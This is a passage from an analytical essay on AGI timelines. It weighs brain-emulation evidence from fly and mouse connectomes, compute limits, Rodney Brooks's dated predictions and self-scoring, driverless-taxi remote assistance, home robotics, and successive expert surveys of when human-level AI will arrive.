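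The team then used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 had one. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting no effect every time would have scored 87%, since only 14 types had any effect. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were right. Without the experiment on the 106 types, the figure is 84%, which is the fairer one to quote.

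Some of the model's correct predictions were hard to guess from the diagram. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the grooming neuron strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The second group may have a weaker effect because it also excites neurons that block the signal.

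The model gave no role to a cell type called Usnea, which flies need to feed on sugar. Neurons need a certain gene to process neuropeptides, and when the team disabled it only in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The model therefore probably failed because the wiring diagram leaves out chemical signaling, as it does in the worm. The model also got an inhibitory cell type called Phantom wrong. All the model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also leaves out hunger, learning and the direct electrical junctions between neurons.

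The fly's 91% and the worm's score below 0 partly reflect different tests. Most of the fly predictions were about whether a neuron responds or matters at all, and Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The worm test required predicting the size of every response. An emulation has to pass a test closer to the worm's, and for longer than one reflex.

Training can supply some of the missing numbers. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network from the wiring of 64 types of neuron that help a fly see movement, but left the properties of the neurons and synapses open. They then set 734 unknown values by training the network to detect motion in films. The simulated neurons behaved much like the real ones in 26 earlier studies. This mix of copying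 and learning works because the researchers knew what the circuit was for, but nobody can write down the task of a whole brain. We also learn little from it about chemical signals or how synapses change with experience.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from the wiring alone that six types of fly neuron help to recognise shapes, and left the prediction for others to test. For the rest of the fly's brain, somebody will probably have to repeat the worm experiment. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests that this may be manageable, because the fly's neurons seem to act in small groups that hardly affect each other. This grouping was also inferred from the wiring and needs experiments to confirm it.

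### The mouse's visual cortex

In 2025 the MICrONS project, a large American collaboration, published the closest equivalent for a mammal. Researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched films, then mapped the wiring of the same cubic millimetre of its visual cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues report that software detected 523 million synapses there. Neurons that respond to similar features of an image were more likely to connect to each other, even when they were in different layers or areas.

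That link between structure and activity is real but only statistical. It helps in guessing which neurons are connected, but it isn't nearly enough to calculate what each of them will do. The size of a synapse gives only a rough idea of its strength, and many of the signals reaching these neurons come from outside the mapped cube. The larger gap is in learning, because the map shows the synapses at one moment without the rules by which they change. An emulation without those rules couldn't learn a new job, so it wouldn't be AGI however well it reproduced the mouse's or the person's reflexes.

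### The cost of more detail

If the skeptics are right that simple neurons aren't enough, the 2008 roadmap's figures show how much longer it would take to get enough computing power. The table divides the roadmap's estimates by 86 billion neurons and uses its slower trend (tenfold every 6.4 years) and a budget of $10 billion, the low end of Schons's range for a human emulation.

| What the model must include | FLOP per second for each neuron | Extra wait compared with the first row | Year when $10 billion buys enough |
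|---|---|---|---|
| Firing and synapses | $10^{7}$ | none | 2016 |
| Ion channels and currents | $10^{11}$ | 26 years | 2042 |
| Metabolites and neurotransmitters | $10^{14}$ | 45 years | 2061 |
| Proteins and their states | $10^{16}$ | 58 years | 2074 |
| Individual molecules | $10^{32}$ | 160 years | 2175 |

Schons's optimistic date is the late 2040s, so having to model ion channels in detail wouldn't delay it if everything else was ready. Having to model neurotransmitters would add ten or fifteen years, and proteins about twenty-five. These delays may be overestimates for the chemistry that the worm and fly models lacked, because a peptide signal between two neurons can be represented as one more connection with its own strength and timing, which takes very little compute.

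The trend can't continue as far as the last row. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Simulating a human brain molecule by molecule takes $10^{43}$ FLOP a second, and if each operation erases even one bit, the computer would use over 150,000 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So if Changizi's "all the way down" means molecules, ordinary computers will never run the simulation, and the 2175 date comes only from extending the trend past this limit.

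The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis also says never, for a different reason. He told Kathleen Miles of Noema Magazine that a brain can't be reduced to an algorithm, that evolution would not produce it again if rerun, and that nobody can predict what he will search for online tomorrow. But an emulation starts from a finished brain, so it doesn't need to rerun evolution. It also doesn't need to predict a particular search, just as weather models produce realistic weather without predicting whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year. Nicolelis would need to show that neurons do something no program can approximate, and the fly results give no sign of that. Miles contrasts his view with that of Winfried Denk, the inventor of a brain-mapping technique, who guessed around 2015 that a digital replica of a person's mind might be possible in roughly 40 years.

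Measurement is a bigger obstacle than computing. Scanning a human brain at ten times the resolution in every direction produces a thousand times as much data, about 30 terabytes per neuron instead of 30 gigabytes. If storage gets cheaper as fast as computing does, the extra data adds a delay of about 19 years.

Scanning dead tissue still doesn't show how signals spread. Suppose researchers could record a whole brain at once and switched on its neurons one at a time, 30 seconds apart, as the Princeton team did with worms. Testing every neuron once would take seven weeks for a fly, 67 years for a mouse and 82,000 years for a human. Switching on a thousand widely spaced neurons at a time would cut the human figure to 82 years, but nobody could do this to a living person. Researchers would have to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure instead. If learning to do so takes a generation longer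 than Schons hopes, his slower dates of about 2070 to 2100 are reasonable. Forecasts of millennia would be reasonable only if the details that matter were on a far smaller scale than the chemistry that the worm and fly models are known to lack.

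## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Nobody can score forecasts of human brain emulation yet, because even the optimistic ones put it two decades away. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has the best public record among people with long timelines. He expects AGI to take centuries, but he has also made dozens of smaller predictions that people can check much sooner. Brooks ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95.

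### How he picks a date

Brooks uses three labels for his predictions. "No earlier than 2028" means that something won't happen before 2028, "by 2027" means that it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means that it won't happen before 2050. Some predictions have both an earliest and a latest date.

Brooks chooses dates by asking how much of a technology already exists. He calls electric cars easy because they can use a century of work on brakes, windows and steering. The hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, needed new seals, new life support, and a way to reach a capsule stuck a hundred miles from a station. He assumes a technology is a long way off if nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory, and he still expects a long wait if only prototypes exist. He thinks even this method tends to be too optimistic. Using it, he would have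 predicted that the whole internet would adopt the 1996 version of its addressing system by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 only between 2% and 20% of traffic used it, depending on the type of traffic.

Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, explains the bad predictions of others by saying that they confuse four speeds:

- A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer.
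- Hype can spread in months. Advertisements for "AI agents" covered San Francisco's buses within about a year.
- Large-scale deployment takes about twenty years for software and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of deployment.

When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people in every earlier boom had also thought their own time was special. That is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence about how long the current cycle will take. He had once told an interviewer that a practical product needs a laboratory demonstration thirty years earlier. This rule fits self-driving cars well, since a van drove itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987 and empty Waymo cars appeared on public roads in Arizona in late 2017. Language models developed much faster. Researchers published the design behind them in June 2017, and ChatGPT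 was famous by 2023. Brooks can keep his long cycle by counting from 1943, when the first mathematical model of a neuron was published, but the rule can fit almost any product if the starting point is that flexible.

### 2200, then 2300

Brooks's 2018 tables don't include AGI. The writer Martin Ford asked him and the other people he interviewed for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) when there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. Brooks said AGI was achievable and gave the year 2200, "but it's just a guess". He added that some things take hundreds of years. The 18 guesses in the survey chapter, which the publisher Packt has put online, range from Ray Kurzweil's 2029 to Brooks's 2200. Five people declined to guess.

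In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019), Brooks wrote that he wished he had said 2300 and that he was already using that year in his talks. He had added a century to his estimate within about a year, without any new calculation.

In 2018 he had also written that AI was less than 1% of the way to human level. That estimate fits poorly with a date of 2200 if past progress is extrapolated, as in Hanson's method. If the field covered 1% of the distance in the 62 years from 1956 to 2018, covering all of it would take 6,200 years, while a date of 2200 implies 244. Brooks admitted that he had made up the percentage and might have inflated it tenfold or more, which would make the total even longer.

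He may also be less of an outlier than he thinks. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks says that in surveys he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person. The average guess in Ford's survey was 2099. The three earliest guesses were 2029, 2036 and 2038, so the 14 people between them and Brooks must have averaged about 2106. At least one of them therefore expected a wait of about 88 years or more, so Brooks's 182 years was at most about twice the next longest wait.

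His 2019 post does offer an argument for a late date. A machine with all human abilities could drive a car, so

$$T_{\text{driving}} \le T_{\text{AGI}}$$

where each $T$ is the year in which machines first have the ability. Brooks then cited Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, who had spoken of 30 to 50 years for driverless cars. Counting from 2019, that would rule out AGI before about 2049.

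The inequality is sound if AGI includes driving, but an AGI that arrived in 2035 could drive, and Urmson's estimate for driving would be wrong. The estimate supports a later date for AGI only if one already assumes that AGI won't come first. A reader also quoted Urmson as expecting small deployments within five years, then a phase-in of driverless cars over 30 to 50 years. On that reading, Brooks treated a deployment time as an invention time, which is the confusion he warns others about. Brooks answered that Urmson clearly meant cars able to drive anywhere without help.

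### The AI and robotics predictions

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks settled every remaining prediction dated before 2030. The table combines those verdicts with the fuller comments in his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 |
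| A conversational agent with long-term context that doesn't fall into obvious patterns | Laboratory no earlier than 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Laboratory no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet, later dates "in real danger" |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open, with very slow progress |
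| A robot that helps the elderly with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Right, settled early |
| A robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door | Laboratory no earlier than 2025, deployed 2028 | Right, settled early |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open, "not at all there" |
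| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

The first row is his best-known successful prediction about AI. Brooks had said that the key papers would already exist by 2018, and they did. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea the next big thing would be language models. Before 2023 he had thought it might be a mixture of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

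Language models are deep networks trained by gradient descent, so it is debatable whether they are "beyond deep learning". A commenter whom Brooks addressed as Yann raised almost the same objection in 2018, saying that the general method of deep learning wouldn't go away. Brooks answered that he meant only that the excitement would move to a new "poster child". On that reading his verdict is fair, but the prediction was easier to fulfill, and he did not foresee how far the existing method would go.

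The row on conversational agents is the only one in which Brooks gave a definite year, already past, for a new ability to reach the public. He accepts that chatbots no longer fall into obvious patterns, but objects that they have no real memory of past events and don't learn continuously from experience. Chatbots that keep notes on earlier conversations do part of this, so another judge might score his prediction more favorably than he does.

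People may later disagree about whether the last three predictions in the table have come true. Brooks wrote in 2018 that he would need a new post to explain the one about a mouse, and the table gives no test for it. By an "ongoing existence" he means that no day repeats another. He had told Ford that AI programs live "in a sea of now", without knowing that today is a different day from yesterday. A reader objected that the word "seems" in the dog prediction lets designers take shortcuts, and guessed that people could have a pet-like robot within five years.

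### What a correct prediction costs

Brooks grades his own predictions in *predictions scorecard*. He counts a "no earlier than" date as accurate if the event hasn't happened when that year arrives, however late it then comes.

For example, Brooks predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. In 2025 the share was under 8.5%, so he marks the prediction right, although he says the date was probably "wildly optimistic". A prediction of "no earlier than 2019" would also have been right, even though it rules out far fewer years.

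Brooks sometimes forgets this rule. His 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "no earlier than" dates, so a delay can only make them more likely to hold. Yet he says they are in danger because nobody has produced a laboratory demonstration. He evidently also thinks of them as rough arrival dates. As arrival dates, his 2018 forecasts were often too hopeful, as he says himself.

His early dates were still informative because prominent people were predicting the opposite. By his count, executives had made 20 predictions about self-driving cars by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those came true. Beating those executives is good evidence of judgment, but it doesn't show how he would compare with a more careful forecaster who gave a probability for each year.

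Newspapers have mostly repeated the marks Brooks gives his own predictions. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*, quoting a newspaper column, reports 14 accurate predictions in 2023, some counted as accurate because an event had not happened. Brooks says he has never changed the wording or dates, but one date differs slightly between versions. The original post puts the first limited driverless taxi service no earlier than 2022, while his 2026 tables give 2021.

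### Taxis with remote helpers

The prediction that counts most against Brooks's record is that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years before his date.

Brooks doesn't count it as a failure, because people help the cars. Passengers can call customer agents. Other workers look at images from the cars and give instructions, such as to ignore a traffic signal that has lost power. Gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. The Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026) contrasts his account with the claim on Waymo's website of "fully autonomous technology that is always in control". Brooks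 says remote help is thought to be needed every few miles, but the companies don't publish the figure, so outsiders can't check it.

The help matters less on ordinary days than in an emergency. If a car travels 15 miles an hour and needs help every five miles, and each request takes 30 seconds, it needs 90 seconds of human attention an hour. One person could therefore look after up to 40 cars, and 25 people could look after 1,000. But if all 1,000 cars need help at once, each person has 40 requests to handle, and the last car in each queue stands still for 20 minutes.

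Something like this happened on December 20, 2025, when San Francisco lost power. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but a sudden increase in their requests for confirmation had caused delays and added to congestion. A service that needs one helper for dozens of cars has removed most of the human driving, though Brooks is right that this isn't the independence companies once promised.

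In 2019 Brooks set three conditions for saying that autonomous taxis were on the road. The taxis had to run without a safety driver, take paying members of the public where they chose to go, and share ordinary streets with human drivers. Waymo's San Francisco service meets all three. He added that a real taxi must go anywhere a taxi can go today, and his case against counting Waymo is better on this point. After two dozen rides in 2025, he complained that Waymo chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him at his house.

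His treatment of remote help isn't consistent either. In July 2026 he decided early that he was right about another prediction, that 50 of the 100 biggest American cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028. To make it harder for himself, he agreed to count services like Waymo's despite their remote help. His verdict looks safe, because Waymo had five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. But if Waymo counts as driverless there, it should also count for the 2032 prediction, and his only remaining defence of that prediction is that the pick-up points are awkward.

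So Brooks was probably about eight years too pessimistic about when a usable driverless taxi would arrive, but right about how slowly it would spread. Waymo also withdrew from freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents. However, Brooks wrote that August that Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, where an estimate a year earlier had put 800 on the road. The licensed vehicles may not all be in service, but the gap suggests that Waymo expects to keep growing quickly.

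### Robots at home

Brooks has a stronger case on indoor navigation. Four-year-olds can climb the stairs of a house they have never seen and open a door with an unfamiliar handle. He says no robot suited to a home has been shown to cross clutter and manage even one step. The best home robots he knows, including Amazon's Astro, navigate well on a single floor.

Brooks's verdict depends partly on what counts as a home robot. He excludes small four-legged machines because he considers them unsafe around children and useless for anything but scrambling about. But his 2018 prediction only required a robot that could get around the house. On a stricter reading, Brooks would be wrong if a robot dog had already done that in a laboratory before 2026.

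Helping an old person out of bed is much harder for a robot than crossing a room, because the robot has to support a moving body without hurting the person. Brooks thinks most companies train robots on the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a video of someone folding a shirt doesn't record what the person's hands feel. Brooks also won't stand within three feet of a walking humanoid robot, in case it falls.

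Brooks has a commercial interest here, since he is chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots. But other evidence from 2026 mostly supports him. *人形機器人沒未來？*, a Taiwanese newspaper article by 田, summarises American reports on humanoid robots. A $20,000 home robot from the company 1X has limited autonomy and relies on remote staff when it learns new chores. At a humanoid robot conference in December 2025, a robot barista made lattes with a 95% success rate, while another robot tried for several minutes to fold a T-shirt and failed. The article also mentions Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher who disagrees with Brooks about humanoids.

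In November 2026, Rachman, Lemon and Brady described robots making beds and handing coffee to residents of a care home in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, but they set the scene in 2036. They wrote that it would remain fiction unless engineers could make such robots safe. This evidence makes a robot that can wash and lift an old person by 2028 very unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a laboratory breakthrough next year.

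### What he missed, and his bets to 2036

Brooks says that in 2018 he failed to foresee how fast launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would increase. SpaceX had launched it 46 times in its first eight years. By the start of 2026 the total was 582, a growth rate of about 37% a year, which Brooks calls very high for such complex hardware. The Falcon 9 is an exception to his rule that deployment is slow. About half the launches carried SpaceX's own internet satellites, so the company didn't have to wait for other customers to want more launches.

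He has been less successful at predicting the limits of software. In his 2018 post, he wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things people can do, and that AI would remain a set of "point solutions" for a long time. Within about five years, a single language model could translate, write programs and explain physics. Such a model couldn't do everything a person can, but it is hard to call it a point solution.

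Hiltzik, in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, quotes Brooks's January 2024 warning that another AI winter "may" be "just around the corner". None had come by late 2026. In June 2024, according to TechCrunch (2024), Brooks argued against expecting later versions of ChatGPT to keep improving exponentially. He compared them to Apple's iPod, whose storage doubled repeatedly until it reached 160 gigabytes, then stopped growing because nobody needed more. The comparison is weak because people with enough storage for their music may still want AI that programs better. METR's task horizon continued to double every few months after June 2024.

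In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions for the years up to 2036. He expects useful language-model products to depend on explaining which data led to an answer and on extra mechanisms that keep a model "boxed in". He points to coding assistants and to Google's Gemini, which now adds links to its answers. A link lets a reader check a claim but doesn't show which training data produced it, so the first half of his prediction is still mostly unmet.

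The second half already has some support. For example, OpenAI tripled a model's ARC-AGI-3 score by changing only its harness. But Brooks also says that more training doesn't necessarily improve a model, and the recent gains in mathematics make it hard to believe that extra mechanisms account for most of the progress. His prediction will be difficult to score because he names no task that language models will fail at in 2035.

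### Slow robots and fast software

Brooks's success with robots is relevant to AGI only to the extent that AGI needs a body. HLMI, the target in the AI Impacts surveys, includes physical work, so his doubts about dexterity are directly relevant to it. But a program running in a data centre could meet Google DeepMind's definition of AGI even if every care home still relied on human staff.

Even Brooks's four speeds distinguish deployment from research. Deployment in fifty cities depends on factories, permits and local politics. Inventing AGI is a research problem, and Brooks himself says research can stall for decades and then produce major improvements every six months.

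Suppose someone who expects AGI in 2035 gives each of three predictions a 90% chance of being right: no fifty-city taxi service, no elder-care robot and no doorstep delivery robot before 2028. Someone who expects AGI in 2200 gives each a 99% chance. If all three come true, and we treat them as independent, the evidence favours the later date by

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^3 \approx 1.33$$

Someone who started at 50% would then give the later date a 57% chance. The real effect is probably smaller, because all three predictions depend on how hard it is to operate machines in crowded, untidy places.

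Brooks did make a direct claim about learned systems in the essay with the flight analogy. He compared deep learning to aircraft and human-level intelligence to the Moon, and wrote that a hundred years of improving the basic architecture wouldn't get us there and that we would need to invent the equivalent of a rocket. He admits that he held this belief before he found the analogy, and the analogy can't show that human-level intelligence is out of reach of improved deep learning.

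It does imply something testable, though. Brooks also predicted in 2025 that researchers will try new kinds of artificial neuron but that no clear winner will have replaced today's by 2036. If he is right about both, nobody will build AGI before 2036. If a descendant of today's networks does the full range of human cognitive work by 2035, he will have been wrong about AGI by centuries, even if his robot predictions are still correct.

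## Expert surveys and the remaining doubters

Brooks's guess of 2200 was the latest of the 18 Ford collected, so it is a poor guide to what most experts believed. Researchers have surveyed much larger groups since the 1970s. The typical forecast has usually been a few decades away, and over the last ten years the forecast wait has become shorter. But one way of asking the question still produces a date near the end of the century.

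### The first surveys

In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. According to a summary quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review of AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, hardly anyone expected human-level computers in under 20 years, and the answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

The first group's date passed in 1992 without human-level AI. The second group's date was 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which wrote fluently but couldn't have done most jobs. The people who said "more than 50" were right, although their answer set no upper limit. These answers came at the end of what Muehlhauser considers the peak of AI hype, from 1956 to 1973, so the early experts were less overoptimistic than people often claim.

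The next survey of leading researchers came four decades later, in 2012 and 2013. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) asked several groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Muehlhauser trusts only one of the groups, the hundred most cited living AI scientists, of whom 29 replied. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2050, and their mean was 2072. For a 90% chance, the median was 2070 and the mean was 2168. A few very late answers can produce a gap that large. For example, if nine people say 2070 and one says 3050, the mean is 2168.

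Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when human-level AI will arrive tend to guess between 10 and 50 years, because a shorter estimate seems rash and a longer one seems overconfident. Looking at a chart of past forecasts, he thought the typical predicted date had moved about a year later each year. He also confidently predicted that no machine would match the median worker in 95% of occupations within ten years. That period ended in 2026, and he was right, because many occupations involve physical work.

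### Four surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth in a series of surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50% probability, assuming science continues without major disruption.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Wait (years) | Full automation of labor | Gap (years) |
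|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It gives 2059 as the forecast from the 2022 survey, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, describes its own forecast of 2047 as 13 years earlier than the 2022 one, which implies 2060.

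The forecast wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from about 45, in little more than eight years. If researchers were only choosing a comfortably distant date, the wait would have stayed about the same. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which AI Impacts ran 14 months apart with mostly identical questions. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but the sample also changed, from authors at two venues to authors at six, so the two groups aren't perfectly comparable.

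Selection bias is a growing problem in these surveys. In 2016, about 21% of the people invited took part. For the latest survey, Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or 10%, and AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants.

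A very different group answered a forecasting survey about AI progress in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, using the same definition that produced a median of 2042 elsewhere. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Hanson's informal survey found the same split between newcomers and veterans, and people who volunteer to forecast AI are probably also more excited about it than most.

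The medians in the table also depend partly on how AI Impacts combines the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each set of three and then averages the curves, and both steps involve judgment. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years, but the combined curve reached 50% only after 122 years.

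The same paper reports that ordinary researchers' median answer for a 90% chance of full automation was 200 years, so the typical respondent in 2016 gave a 10% chance to dates after 2216.

### Every task and every occupation

Full automation of labor sets the same standard as HLMI, but for every occupation instead of every task. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do all tasks can presumably do all occupations:

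$$T_{\text{every occupation}} \le T_{\text{every task}}$$

The 2024 medians break this rule by 56 years. Individual researchers may still be consistent, because AI Impacts asks each of them only one of the two questions, chosen at random. But groups drawn at random from the same researchers should give similar answers to similar questions.

Sarma and colleagues' explanation that full automation also requires deployment doesn't fit the wording of the survey questions. Both are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

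The questions that come just before this one probably matter more. Researchers in the occupations group first give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of, say, a psychotherapist will have a particular obstacle in mind when asked about all occupations. "Every task" is abstract, and may bring to mind things computers already do.

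In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz wonders what the surveyed researchers think would happen between the two dates. Machines would already do everything better than people, including AI research, but it would take generations before they could do every job. He notes that the researchers who ran the survey were also confused by this. Portfolio reports that they still can't fully explain the gap in the 2024 data.

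Smaller changes in wording matter as well. A survey might ask one researcher for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, and another for the chance of success within 20 years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years for the same definition. That is two or three times the latest shift in the HLMI median, from 2047 to 2042, but this shift could still be real because AI Impacts used the same mix of wordings each time. The direction is more believable than either median date, since the medians for HLMI and full automation both moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. Between 2016 and 2022 they had moved in opposite directions, HLMI one year earlier and full automation 26 years later.

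### Milestones that have come due

Nobody can check the median forecast of 2061 yet, but in 2016 AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower tasks. For several of these, the forecast date has passed or somebody built a machine that could do the task before then.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
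| Beat a professional games tester at every Atari game | 2025 | Agent57 did so on the standard 57 games in 2020 |
| Write readable Python for simple algorithms | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4, by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Probably late 2025 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | No clear demonstration by late 2026 |
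| Build any LEGO set from its instructions with ordinary robot hardware | 2024 | No clear demonstration by late 2026 |
| Beat the best Go players after practicing no more than they have | 2034 | Open |

In 2016, AI Impacts asked experts when a program would beat the best Go players after learning from no more games than a human champion plays. The wording of the question included estimates that AlphaGo had probably played about 100 million games and Lee Sedol about 50,000, or 2,000 times fewer. People often leave out this condition and say that experts thought a computer was more than a decade away from beating the best players, and that AlphaGo then did it almost at once. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, before the survey began. A Go forecast that did miss came in 2014, when Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed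 that victory over a top player was perhaps ten years off.

The researchers were wrong about mathematics by about a quarter of a century. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best student got 90. The date is open to dispute, because the problems had been public for almost a year and the model was allowed far more computation than a student could do in the exam time. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had nearly reached the maximum score on much harder problems, which left little room for dispute.

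Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, did no better. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's AI achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025. Measured by squared error, where 1 is the worst possible score, the experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95.

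The two clear cases where forecasts were too early, laundry and LEGO, both require manual dexterity. Researchers expected robots to fold clothes by 2022 and machines to match the best young mathematicians by 2050, but roughly the reverse happened. A median forecast for "all tasks" combines errors like these. If HLMI requires machines to do every physical task, the recent successes in mathematics may be less of a step towards it than they seem.

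The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment website from scratch, download and fine-tune a language model by itself, and write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one. The first two seem set to happen well before then, since coding agents now do longer jobs than either. Whether a song counts as indistinguishable depends on how carefully people listen.

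### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The survey defines AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, such as law, management and physics. The system doesn't have to do physical work such as plumbing.

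The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, at some point before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that it happens before 2100, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. People tend to quote the 2050 without the assumption. With it, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

so 2050 isn't the year in which these experts think AGI becomes more likely than not. If the other half of the 80% is spread evenly over the years from 2050 to 2100, the chance reaches 50% in about 2063. This is only a rough correction, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people. It does show that a fifth of the typical expert's probability lies after 2100 or on never, which is a substantial allowance for long timelines.

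The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. One's estimate should therefore be earlier than the panel's, but it's hard to know by how much. Experts who underestimated progress in olympiad mathematics may not be making the same mistake about work such as managing a hospital.

A smaller survey from October 2026 gives much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI, defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% within three to five. Only 3.9% said that nobody can build it. Because the sample is small and the response rate is unknown, these percentages could easily be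 ten points off.

### Forecasts that came too early

AI company leaders have often been wrong in the opposite direction from the surveys. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known predictions. Of the five it counted as settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In May 2026 Anthropic reported a figure of over 80% for its own code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026)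 puts that share in the low single digits in January 2025, so Amodei was right that programming was about to change dramatically, but he expected the change to come sooner and spread more widely than it did.

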